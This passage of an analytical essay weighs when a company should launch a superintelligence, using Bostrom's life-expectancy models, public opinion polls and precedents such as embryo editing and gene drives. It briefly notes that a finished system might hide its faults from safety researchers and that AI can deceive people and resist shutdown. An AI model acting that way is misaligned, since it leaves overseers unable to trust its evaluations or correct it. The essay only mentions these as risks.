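Assuming a longer lifespan after the launch barely changes the model's results once the company can choose its launch date. Another reader objected that a lifespan of a million years instead of 1,400 would have made an immediate launch optimal in the model in all but extreme cases. But even with an endless lifespan, the 18.6 percent threshold would rise only to 19.2 percent, and the best wait for a 50 percent risk would shorten from 9.4 years to 9.1. The effect is small because a longer life after the launch makes it more important both to live until the launch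 and to survive it.

### Two years spent asking

Suppose the directors spend two years on hearings and a world vote before they launch, while safety research keeps removing 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The formula for E(t) gives the gain or loss from waiting those two years.

If the risk today is 5 percent, people would live another 1,330 years on average after an immediate launch and 1,280 after a two-year wait, or 3.8 percent less. With a risk of 20 percent, waiting two years lowers the average from 1,120 years to 1,118, or 0.2 percent. With a risk of 50 percent, it raises the average from 700 years to 794, or 13.5 percent, because two years of research would save more people than would die of ordinary causes in that time. But if the risk is 20 percent and research achieves nothing, the wait lowers life expectancy by 4.7 percent.

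These figures compare asking for consent with an immediate launch, which is a fair comparison only if the directors would otherwise be right to launch immediately. At a 50 percent risk, the best wait in the model is 9.4 years whether or not they ask anyone, so a vote during the first two years adds no delay. At 20 percent, safety justifies eight months of waiting, and the other sixteen months lower life expectancy by about 0.3 percent. The vote accounts for the whole delay only at 5 percent. Getting consent therefore reduces life expectancy only if it makes the wait longer than safety would require anyway. Even at a low risk, there could be no loss if the company asked people while its engineers were still building the system.

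So asking the public does the most harm when the system is already fairly safe. This gives a company an incentive to understate the risk, because a lower estimate gives it a better excuse for not asking. If it tells the public that the risk is 5 percent when it is really 50, it can claim that a vote would take 50 years of life from each person, when the vote could in fact be held during a wait that everyone needs anyway. An outside estimate of the risk therefore matters as much for deciding whether there is time to vote as for deciding how to vote.

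### How fast people actually die

A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's rate gives people the right number of remaining years on average, but it assumes the same risk of death every year at every age, so a child is as likely to die this year as her grandfather. In reality, most people have a low risk of dying for decades, and then the risk rises rapidly.

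The now-or-never calculation uses only the average of 40 years, so this doesn't affect it. But the best launch date depends on how many people die during the wait. Their ages don't matter, because after a successful launch the 82-year-old man would have as many years ahead of him as his granddaughter. With safety progress of 10 percent a year and the actual death rate, the threshold for an immediate launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent.

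The two years of asking look much cheaper as a result:

| Risk today | Yearly safety progress | Change in life expectancy, death rate of 1 in 40 | Change in life expectancy, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| 20% | 10% | −0.2% | +3.3% |
| 50% | 10% | +13.5% | +17.5% |
| 20% | none | −4.7% | −1.3% |

The difference is larger for longer waits. In the model, 22 percent of people die within ten years, while Barnett's figure for people now alive was 8.3 percent. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and the world votes to wait ten years. Waiting would lower life expectancy by about 9 percent with the model's death rate, but raise it by about 7 percent with Barnett's figure, because the research would cut the risk to 7 percent while relatively few people died. If Barnett's figure is right, voters who chose the ten-year wait would, on average, serve their own interests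 better than directors who launched on 1 June.

This correction uses the present death rate, which would give people another 130 years on average if it never changed. People now alive will die faster as they age, so the correction understates deaths during a very long wait. For a 20 percent risk, the formula gives an optimal wait of about 11 years at the present rate, and allowing for ageing would shorten that to perhaps ten. If safety research makes no progress, any wait still lowers life expectancy, although a short one lowers it by much less than the original model implies.

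Bostrom's argument for waiting longer if longevity medicine improves also depends on a lower death rate. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about as much risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. The actual death rate already supports part of this argument, even without a medical breakthrough.

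### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the basic formula, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom adds a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as a year now. The 1,400 years after a successful launch then count as about 33, and the 40 years without one count as about 18. With this discount, a launch is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, down from 97 percent without discounting.

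Discounting also lengthens the best wait, from eight months to 2.6 years with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent safety progress. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has less reason to risk them for a benefit that lasts for centuries. An advocate of speed can't easily dismiss this as short-sighted, because people often care more about seeing their children grow up than about what they will be doing in 900 years.

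A successful launch might improve life as well as prolong it. If each year afterwards were twice as good as a year now, and people still discounted at 3 percent, launching immediately would be best in the model at any risk below about 25 percent, again with 10 percent safety progress. Without the improvement, that threshold would be 15 percent. Further improvements would raise it by less and less, because a better future also gives people more to lose if the launch kills them. The threshold would be 32 percent if life were ten times as good, and it would never pass 34 percent, however good life became.

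These assumptions can partly make up for the lower death rate. With the actual death rate, a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, the threshold is about 16 percent. But most of the pressure to launch then comes from people's impatience for a better life, not from deaths during the delay, so a company that relied on this version couldn't use the 170,000 daily deaths as its main argument. Impatience and present happiness also vary from person to person, so the directors would have to ask people about them or guess.

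Bostrom's last refinement of the basic model adds caution. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even though the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He represents this caution with a standard utility function in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. The parameter γ sets how quickly the value declines, and he uses 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. With a 20 percent risk, 10 percent progress, a 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, caution changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years.

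This is mild caution. With γ at 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double her remaining life, after discounting. If Häggström is right that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk for a life of 1,000 years, the health-economics figure greatly overstates their willingness to take this gamble. Studies of how patients trade one year against another may also be a poor guide to how anyone would value a thousand years.

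Even this cautious version can recommend launches that would horrify most voters. If the risk starts at 80 percent and research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the model recommends waiting about 32 years and then launching with a 58 percent chance of killing everyone. Under the model's assumptions, waiting any longer would do more harm than good. Anyone who rejects the recommendation therefore has to reject an assumption, and an obvious candidate is the assumption that the end of humanity is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

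### The safety windfall

Researchers may learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. They can test it directly, look for the ways it fails and perhaps use its abilities to make it safer. Bostrom calls this gain a "safety windfall" and expects it to be large at first, then shrink as researchers run out of easy problems.

One of Bostrom's scenarios closely matches the company with a finished system in its data centre. Research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. With the discounting and caution described above, he finds that the company should launch immediately if the initial risk is 1 percent, after 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, after 1.3 years if it is 20 percent, and after 4.1 years if it is 50 percent.

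Spending two years asking the public would fit this schedule quite well. If the risk started at 20 percent, research would lower it to about 10 percent in the first 1.3 years. In the simple count of life-years, even with the model's high death rate, launching after two years would give people about 7.5 percent more life than launching at once. That is about 0.9 percent less than they would get from launching at the best time, roughly eight months earlier. If the directors could complete the vote in sixteen months, people would lose no life-years by waiting for it.

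The windfall is also a reason to finish the system quickly. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent. If the company could skip those five years, its best choice under the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk were 80 percent, hurrying would no longer be the best choice, because the company would also need the slower years of research.

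The rates of progress in these scenarios are assumptions. Researchers might learn a great deal from a finished system, but it might also be good at hiding its faults, in which case they would learn less than it seemed. Building the system quickly would also leave the public fewer years to discuss the launch without delaying it. And the strategy works only if the company pauses once the system is built, when a rival may be close behind and its investors are waiting for revenue.

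The company could use tests to decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models this with a system whose true risk is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Each time researchers cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk. A system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would therefore pass nine tests out of ten, and one with a 20 percent chance would pass eight. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing between these two. They still help a little. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent.

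The best plan in this version is a rule for responding to test results rather than a launch date. If the public voted for a launch on 1 June, they would commit themselves before seeing the results. They could instead approve a rule under which the company launches only after a set number of passes and waits longer after each failure. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do, which is easier to ensure when the company can't change the rule.

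### What the count of life-years leaves out

The critic compared a launch that might kill everyone with one certain to kill a fraction, starting from the paper's 97 percent ceiling on P(doom). In a footnote, Bostrom says that P(doom) can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the now-or-never model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable. Nearly everyone would call that launch monstrous, but in the model it is exactly as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

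Bostrom pointed to his later models, and added that the certain killing ends in extreme inequality even if everyone has the same chance of surviving it. This reply is somewhat persuasive. The certain killing is horrible partly because the survivors live at the victims' expense, whereas in the other launch everyone shares the same fate.

The later models still have this problem. The critic noted that with a 50 percent risk and 5 percent safety progress a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. In the model's accounting, a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing about a third of humanity. People can reasonably reject both the gamble and the certain killing, but a count of expected life-years can't reflect the view that some ways of gaining years are wrong.

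The same critic suspected that a company following the model would never launch. If the model gave a wait of three years, and the company repeated the calculation a year later for the people then alive, it might get three years again, and so on forever. This would happen only if the risk had not fallen. If research had gone as expected, the formula would give two years the next time and one year the time after that. Replacing the dead with newborns would lengthen the wait somewhat, as would an electorate that always stays fairly young, but the wait would still end.

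Endless postponement is more likely to come from how people behave. In a footnote, Bostrom describes someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Voters might balk in the same way each time a launch date approached, since the danger would be immediate and the benefits mostly distant. A rule agreed in advance would help with this problem too.

Other critics objected to the paper's narrow moral basis. One said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that a launch might have results worse than death, such as permanent servitude under the people who controlled the system. The model treats death as the worst outcome, so including worse ones would lower the risk worth taking, perhaps by a lot.

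The reader who found the error in the table tried to measure how much the narrow basis matters by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. That wait lowers the risk to about 6 percent, and people can still expect another 1,008 years of life. Every wait in Bostrom's table grows by at least four years.

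The case for an early launch is therefore fragile, because even a modest concern for the future overturns it. But the sacrifice is more serious than an average of 10 percent suggests, because the loss would be uneven. In the model, about a quarter of people would die during the 11 years and lose everything, while the survivors would have a better chance than before. With actual death rates, the share who died would be nearer a tenth, but the sick and the old would still bear most of the loss.

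When a critic complained that the paper ignored the patient's own preferences, Bostrom answered that someone can analyse the options to help the patient choose. The same analysis could inform a world vote. But Bostrom expects processes that are not "maximally legitimate" to decide the outcome, so he thinks the practical question is how various people might nudge it. His forecast may be good, but it doesn't give the directors a reason to leave the public out.

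### Counting humanity instead of people

In a note on earlier work, Bostrom describes a simple model that Binder published in 2021. It weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. The aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, so ordinary deaths don't count.

The mathematics is almost the same. If m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful launch removes that danger completely, the threshold becomes m<sub>0</sub>/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent a year, and safety research removes 10 percent of the launch risk each year. The company should then wait until the launch risk is below about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this would take 29 years.

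For the same system and the same research, the risk threshold for launching is nearly 19 percent with Bostrom's original figures, about 6 percent with actual death rates, and about 1 percent if only humanity's survival counts. The engineers could agree on every technical fact and still disagree by decades about when to launch, because they disagree about whose loss to count. Concern for humanity's survival can also be a reason to hurry. If other dangers posed a 5 percent chance of human extinction every year, the threshold would rise to 32 percent.

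The economist Charles Jones takes a different approach in a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises. In his model, a planner uses AI to speed up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same chance of extinction, and the planner must decide how long to continue. A 1 percent yearly risk, for example, adds up to 33 percent over 40 years. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If it falls quickly, the planner should stop early. But if AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does.

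Jones's model supports Bostrom's view that the medical benefits matter most. A cure for ageing might justify a risk that faster growth could not. The model is also closer to a gradual launch than to a single irreversible one, because the planner can stop after any year.

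## What people say when they are asked

The directors could find out fairly cheaply what the public thinks before they set a date, because pollsters have already asked tens of thousands of people similar questions. In Europe and North America, more people want AI development to slow down or pause than want it to continue as it is. Only a few polls cover superintelligence itself, and fewer still mention its possible benefits.

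### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, released a survey alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, and weighted their answers to match the national population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

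Before answering, respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) read a short description of superhuman AI. It was defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The short timeline may have made superhuman AI sound more alarming.

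They then chose how developers should proceed. The first and third rows below come from the pollster, the second from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and the last from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| Superhuman AI should be developed | Share of US adults |
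|---|---|
| never | 30% |
| only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| (answers the pollster classed as ambiguous) | 16% |
| through normal business processes | about 11% |
| as quickly as possible | 5% |

The institute accurately reports that 64 percent, the first two rows combined, want superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe or never built. If a company had proof of safety, the second group might approve a launch, but the first would still refuse. Adding the second group to the 16 percent who already favour development would bring support to about 50 percent. Häggström's "solid majority" would then depend on the people with ambiguous views, and support would reach only 66 percent even if all of them agreed.

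Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He seems to be counting everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including people with ambiguous views and people who would leave the matter to normal business processes. Many of these people may not object to what the companies are doing now.

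The survey also asked about several approaches to regulation one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 percent support, and regulating AI like pharmaceuticals had about as much. An immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe had 64 percent, less than regulating AI like software. Governments regulate software far more lightly than drugs, yet these figures imply that more than a third of respondents supported both approaches. People apparently agreed with most proposals that sounded responsible, so the 64 percent for a pause probably overstates how many would choose it over the alternatives.

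The survey asked about longer life and extinction separately, but not which mattered more. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 24 percent must have agreed with both. A larger share, 83 percent, said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The comparison is between different kinds of AI, but it suggests that many people who want cures are less sure about ending death.

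### The polls of 2026

In September 2026 several AI researchers said publicly that their field might kill everyone, and the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace. News organisations then polled the public. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought its speed about right and 8 percent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Very few want to stop altogether. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults, most people wanted to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and it could do both only if China slowed down too.

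The best recent evidence from outside the United States is a poll that Public First carried out for Politico on 13–15 September. It covered more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI was already good enough and continuing it for its significant benefits. The pause was more popular in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and had a clear lead in most of them. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to a bare majority of 51 percent in Britain, while between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted to continue.

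Another poll that month found much stronger support. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In the American part of the Politico poll, 48 percent chose a pause, 31 percent chose to continue and 22 percent didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The two polls sampled somewhat different groups, but wording probably explains much of the gap. Politico's question mentioned what people would give up, whereas voters judging a bill could simply approve of its aims.

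Small changes in wording also produce very different figures for fear of extinction. In the Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from a few weeks later, in which 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Most of the gap comes from the people who called the risk moderate. Without them, Politico's figure falls to 37 percent, close to the other result. In October 2025, the pollster Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians to answer yes or no to whether AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades, and 25 percent said yes.

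People give milder answers about AI in general than about superhuman AI. Days after the Future of Life Institute's survey, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 US adults and found that people saw both risks and benefits in AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Someone who likes a translation app could answer positively in Gallup's poll and still oppose superintelligence.

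China would have about a sixth of the votes in a world referendum, and people there seem much more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos notes that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, so we can't infer from it how Chinese voters would decide on a launch. But the six countries in the Politico poll contain only about 8 percent of the world's people, so we can't infer from their doubts what a majority of humanity would say either.

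The wish for caution in Western countries is fairly well established. Campaigners and news organisations have both found it in their polls, and it is older than the alarm of September 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 percent of 1,118 Americans told YouGov in 2023 that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, sponsored that poll.

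### Longer life for a 1 percent risk

Hardly any of these polls ask people to weigh a longer life against the risk of catastrophe. An exception is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, for which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), a psychologist on the research team, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

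Häggström had predicted that the average person would dismiss a 1 percent risk without considering it, even for a life of 1,000 years. A reader replied that he would happily take 1 percent and would think seriously about 20, and warned Häggström not to assume the result of a referendum. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and the reader suggested a study. The Australian survey supports each of them in part. Half the respondents refused a very small risk, as Häggström expected, and the other half did not. The survey offered 20 extra years instead of several centuries, so a longer life might well have persuaded more people.

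The refusals are still striking, because the offer was extremely generous in years of life. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1 percent risk of death and gain about 20. Even with the standard level of caution that Bostrom borrows from health economics, and without discounting later years, that person should accept a risk of up to about 26 percent for that gain. Half the sample wouldn't accept 1 percent. Either these people are far more cautious than the standard figure implies, or they care about something besides their own remaining years.

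In the same survey, 80 percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Whether the delay would serve their interests depends on how many dying people the new medicine would save. If a successful launch would save all of them, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, then launching now gives people a 95 percent chance of a long life and waiting gives them about 91 percent, because some 8 percent would die during the decade. If the medicine would save only four in ten of those people, as in the earlier estimate of the net toll, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

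Most respondents also supported delays of up to 50 years. Self-interest explains this much less well, because around half of the people now alive would die before a 50-year delay ended. Noetel's account of the question mentions the lower risk but no deaths during the wait. If the question left those deaths out, asking a second version that included them would show how much they matter to people. This would be easy to do, and advocates of speed have the most to gain from it.

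Some of Bostrom's reasons for distrusting what people say they want don't fit the Australian result very well. Different beliefs about the risk should matter less, because the question about longer life set the risk at 1 percent, although some respondents may not have believed that figure. Love for grandchildren may not explain much either, since Bostrom thinks young people's worry about their parents roughly cancels it out. Respondents may have given the answer that sounded respectable, or been bad at thinking about small probabilities, as most people are. They may also have cared about people not yet born.

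His account of people's interests also implies that the old should favor an early launch more than the young do. The polls show no clear sign of this. People aged 55 and over make up just under 40 percent of American adults, but 45 percent of those in Bryson Gillette's survey who wanted superhuman AI either never or only after proof of safety. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times reports more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those over 60, and CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age. Older people may not expect the cures to arrive in time for them, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren.

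### What patients over eighty would give up

Bostrom's evidence against the "full cup" view, the idea that living far beyond seventy adds little, comes from interviews with 414 hospital patients aged 80 and over. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked patients to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. Only 31 percent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69 percent would give up at most one month of the twelve for excellent health. A year later, the patients who were still alive were willing to give up even less time.

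These patients might not want the launch, even though they valued their time so highly, because people who value their remaining time also have more to lose if the launch kills them.

The interviews used a method called the *time trade-off*, in which a person gives up some of her life for certain in exchange for better health. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* contrasts this with the *standard gamble*, in which she risks death for a chance of better health, so her answer depends partly on her attitude to risk. A launch is a standard gamble, which the patients were never offered. If a launch had a 10 percent chance of killing a woman with a year to live, she would lose 1.2 months on average, slightly more than most of these patients would give up for excellent health. They would presumably refuse if the only benefit were good health for the rest of that year. Extra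 years of life might change their minds, but the researchers didn't offer any.

In the study, relatives and other surrogates tended to think patients would give up more time for better health than the patients actually would, and one surrogate in five was wrong by at least three months in the year. The patients also differed greatly from one another. Six percent would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a whole year as they were. Age is not a reliable guide either. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a later review, describes one Dutch study in which older people gave up fewer years than younger ones, and another that found no significant link with age. Tsevat and his colleagues concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly. Close relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would trade for better health, so a company's directors have little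 chance of guessing what millions of strangers would.

### Whether briefing changes the answers

Most poll respondents answer within seconds, on a subject they may have hardly thought about. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives balanced information, questions experts and discusses the issue, and researchers compare participants' answers from before and after.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants came away somewhat more favourable towards AI. Meta had an interest in that result, just as the Future of Life Institute had in its own, and chatbots are a much less frightening subject than superintelligence.

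In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries in England each spent five days considering whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. So informed people may accept a system they can't understand if it offers better medicine, at least when a mistake harms one patient at a time.

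South Korea used a similar exercise in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. In an initial survey, 37 percent of the public wanted construction to resume, 28 percent wanted it to stop and the rest were undecided. After studying the question, 60 percent of the 471 participants voted to resume, although most of them also wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. Briefing people can increase support for a risky technology, but the Korean participants could draw on decades of experience with working reactors.

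Knowing more about AI might also make people more cautious. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 72 percent of those who scored highest on a quiz about AI wanted superhuman AI never or only after proof of safety, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz partly tested whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and knowing those facts both raised their scores and gave them a reason to worry. People who claimed advanced knowledge or worked in AI were more open to unrestricted development, so different kinds of knowledge seem to go with different conclusions.

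The results also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16 percent on nearly the same question. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection. A company that invited its most loyal customers could just as easily get the opposite result.

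The content of the briefing would matter at least as much, because people would be judging a very different launch if they were told that the probability of catastrophe was 50 percent rather than 1 percent. A fair briefing on a 1 June launch would have to give both estimates, explain why the experts disagree, and say how many people are likely to die during a delay.

### Why a poll is not consent

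Even if a good poll found that 60 percent of adults favoured the launch, the directors would not have the public's permission. The poll would cover perhaps 2,000 people in each country, who have no authority to speak for anyone else. Few of them would have been told enough to give informed consent. They would also only have given their opinions, which is different from authorising a company to risk their lives.

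A poll is only a form of consultation, so respondents can't use it to refuse a launch. People who know that their answer has no effect have less reason to think hard about it, and may use it to express anger at technology companies, for example. They might answer differently in a binding vote if they believed that approving the system could kill their children, but that blocking it could lead to their parents' deaths.

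Polls are still quite good evidence against a company's claim that people would agree if asked. If most people say they want AI development to slow down, the directors can hardly presume their consent to a launch on 1 June. A favourable poll is less useful to the directors, because people who would probably consent haven't yet done so. The 60 percent in May would give the directors a good reason to hold a vote, since they would have a fair chance of winning it.

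## Earlier technologies where consent was weighed against lives

No government or company has held a world vote on a technology. But scientists have faced smaller versions of the directors' choice, when they wanted to edit human embryos, release altered mosquitoes, spray particles into the stratosphere and explode the first atomic bomb. In the first three cases they looked for some kind of public agreement. The bomb's makers asked nobody outside their secret project, although some had wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

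### Editing the genes of future children

In 2012, biologists developed CRISPR, a gene-editing method that lets them change DNA at a chosen place far more cheaply than before. Patients whose blood cells are edited don't pass the change on to their children, but a child born from an edited embryo carries the change in every cell and may pass it on. Biologists call editing embryos in this way *heritable* or germline editing.

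In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on how far human gene editing should go. *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the statement by the summit's twelve-member organising committee, concluded that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee worried partly that an edited gene would be hard to remove once it had entered the human population, and would not stay within one country.

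The committee didn't explain how anyone would recognise a consensus. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, the summit wasn't designed to produce one even among the scientists and ethicists who attended. The committee proposed a permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public, but the forum would only have discussed and advised.

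The condition of consensus lasted fourteen months. In February 2017, after a longer study begun at the summit, the US academies concluded that trials of heritable editing could be permissible under strict criteria, such as a serious disease to prevent, no reasonable alternative for the parents, and medical follow-up over several generations. Instead of requiring consensus, the academies wanted the public to take part in a continuing reassessment of the benefits and risks, which amounts to consultation.

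They had a decent reason for the change, since whole societies seldom agree about reproduction, and in vitro fertilisation became routine without a consensus. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher on the 2015 committee, still defended the original condition. She saw consensus as something people work towards together, which needn't be unanimous. On that reading a few objectors couldn't block a trial, but someone would still have to decide how many would be enough to block it.

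In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. Their father had HIV, and he had tried to make the girls resistant to it, although fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus. The parents had signed a form that described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. He Jiankui had neither society's agreement nor properly informed consent from the family. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

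The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position and condemned He's experiment, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019, four members of the 2015 committee, including Baylis, joined fourteen others in calling for a worldwide moratorium instead. Under their proposal, after a fixed period any country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted for about two years and found broad consensus among its own people. The proposal restored the second condition but let each country meet it alone, even though the edited genes would spread beyond its borders.

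A third summit met in London in March 2023. Its organisers called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time" because it was not yet safe enough and there were no adequate rules for it. They called public discussion important in deciding whether to use the technology, but did not make consensus a condition. A third child was born from He's experiment in 2019. As far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the experiment.

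Some critics thought such caution would kill people. In August 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way", arguing that even a year's delay to an effective treatment could mean death or suffering for millions. Julian Savulescu and other philosophers argued the same year that people who hold back life-saving research are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. This is essentially the argument that people die during a delay, and it is a strong argument against delaying treatments for people who are already ill.

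It is much weaker against the 2015 conditions, which delayed only the making of edited babies. The committee wanted laboratory research to continue, and let regulators approve treatments that affect only the patient. One of its examples was editing blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, and British regulators approved such a treatment in November 2023. Heritable editing would have saved few lives in those eight years even if it had been safe, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Waiting would lead to more deaths if editing could one day protect most children from heart disease.

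The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets two similar conditions: broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The safety condition is stricter than the one from 2015. The 2015 committee wanted an appropriate balance of risks and benefits, so it could have accepted some risk if the benefits were large enough. Under the 2025 version, a sizeable minority of worried experts could hold up a superintelligence however large its expected benefits. The public condition is looser than in 2015, because 65 percent support might count as strong buy-in but would hardly be a consensus.

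The two proposals also cover different stages of the work. The 2015 committee allowed scientists to edit embryos in a dish as long as nobody started a pregnancy, whereas the 2025 statement would stop development. That difference is reasonable, because an embryo in a dish can't escape, but a powerful AI system might be dangerous before its makers launch it. But researchers would learn less while they waited under the 2025 ban. The 2015 condition also applied to one use at a time, so a society could accept an edit against a fatal disease and refuse one for height. A general AI system would be much harder to approve one use at a time.

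Neither proposal names anyone who could decide that its public condition had been met. A new committee of experts could therefore drop the condition for heritable editing without asking the public.

### Mosquitoes that spread a gene

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, nearly 1,700 a day, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 percent of them died in WHO's African region, and most were children under five. A *gene drive* might prevent many such deaths by reducing the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria.

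A mosquito normally passes any one of its altered genes to about half its offspring. A gene drive contains CRISPR machinery that cuts the matching chromosome, and when the cell repairs the cut it copies the drive across, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If 1 percent of mosquitoes carry the drive and every carrier passes it to all its young, the share of carriers after n generations is

1 − 0.99<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>,

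which comes to 72 percent after seven generations and more than 99.9 percent after ten. This ignores resistance and any harm to the carriers, both of which would slow the spread. In one version, females that inherit the drive from both parents can't lay eggs. As News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports, researchers have used such drives to wipe out whole populations of caged mosquitoes.

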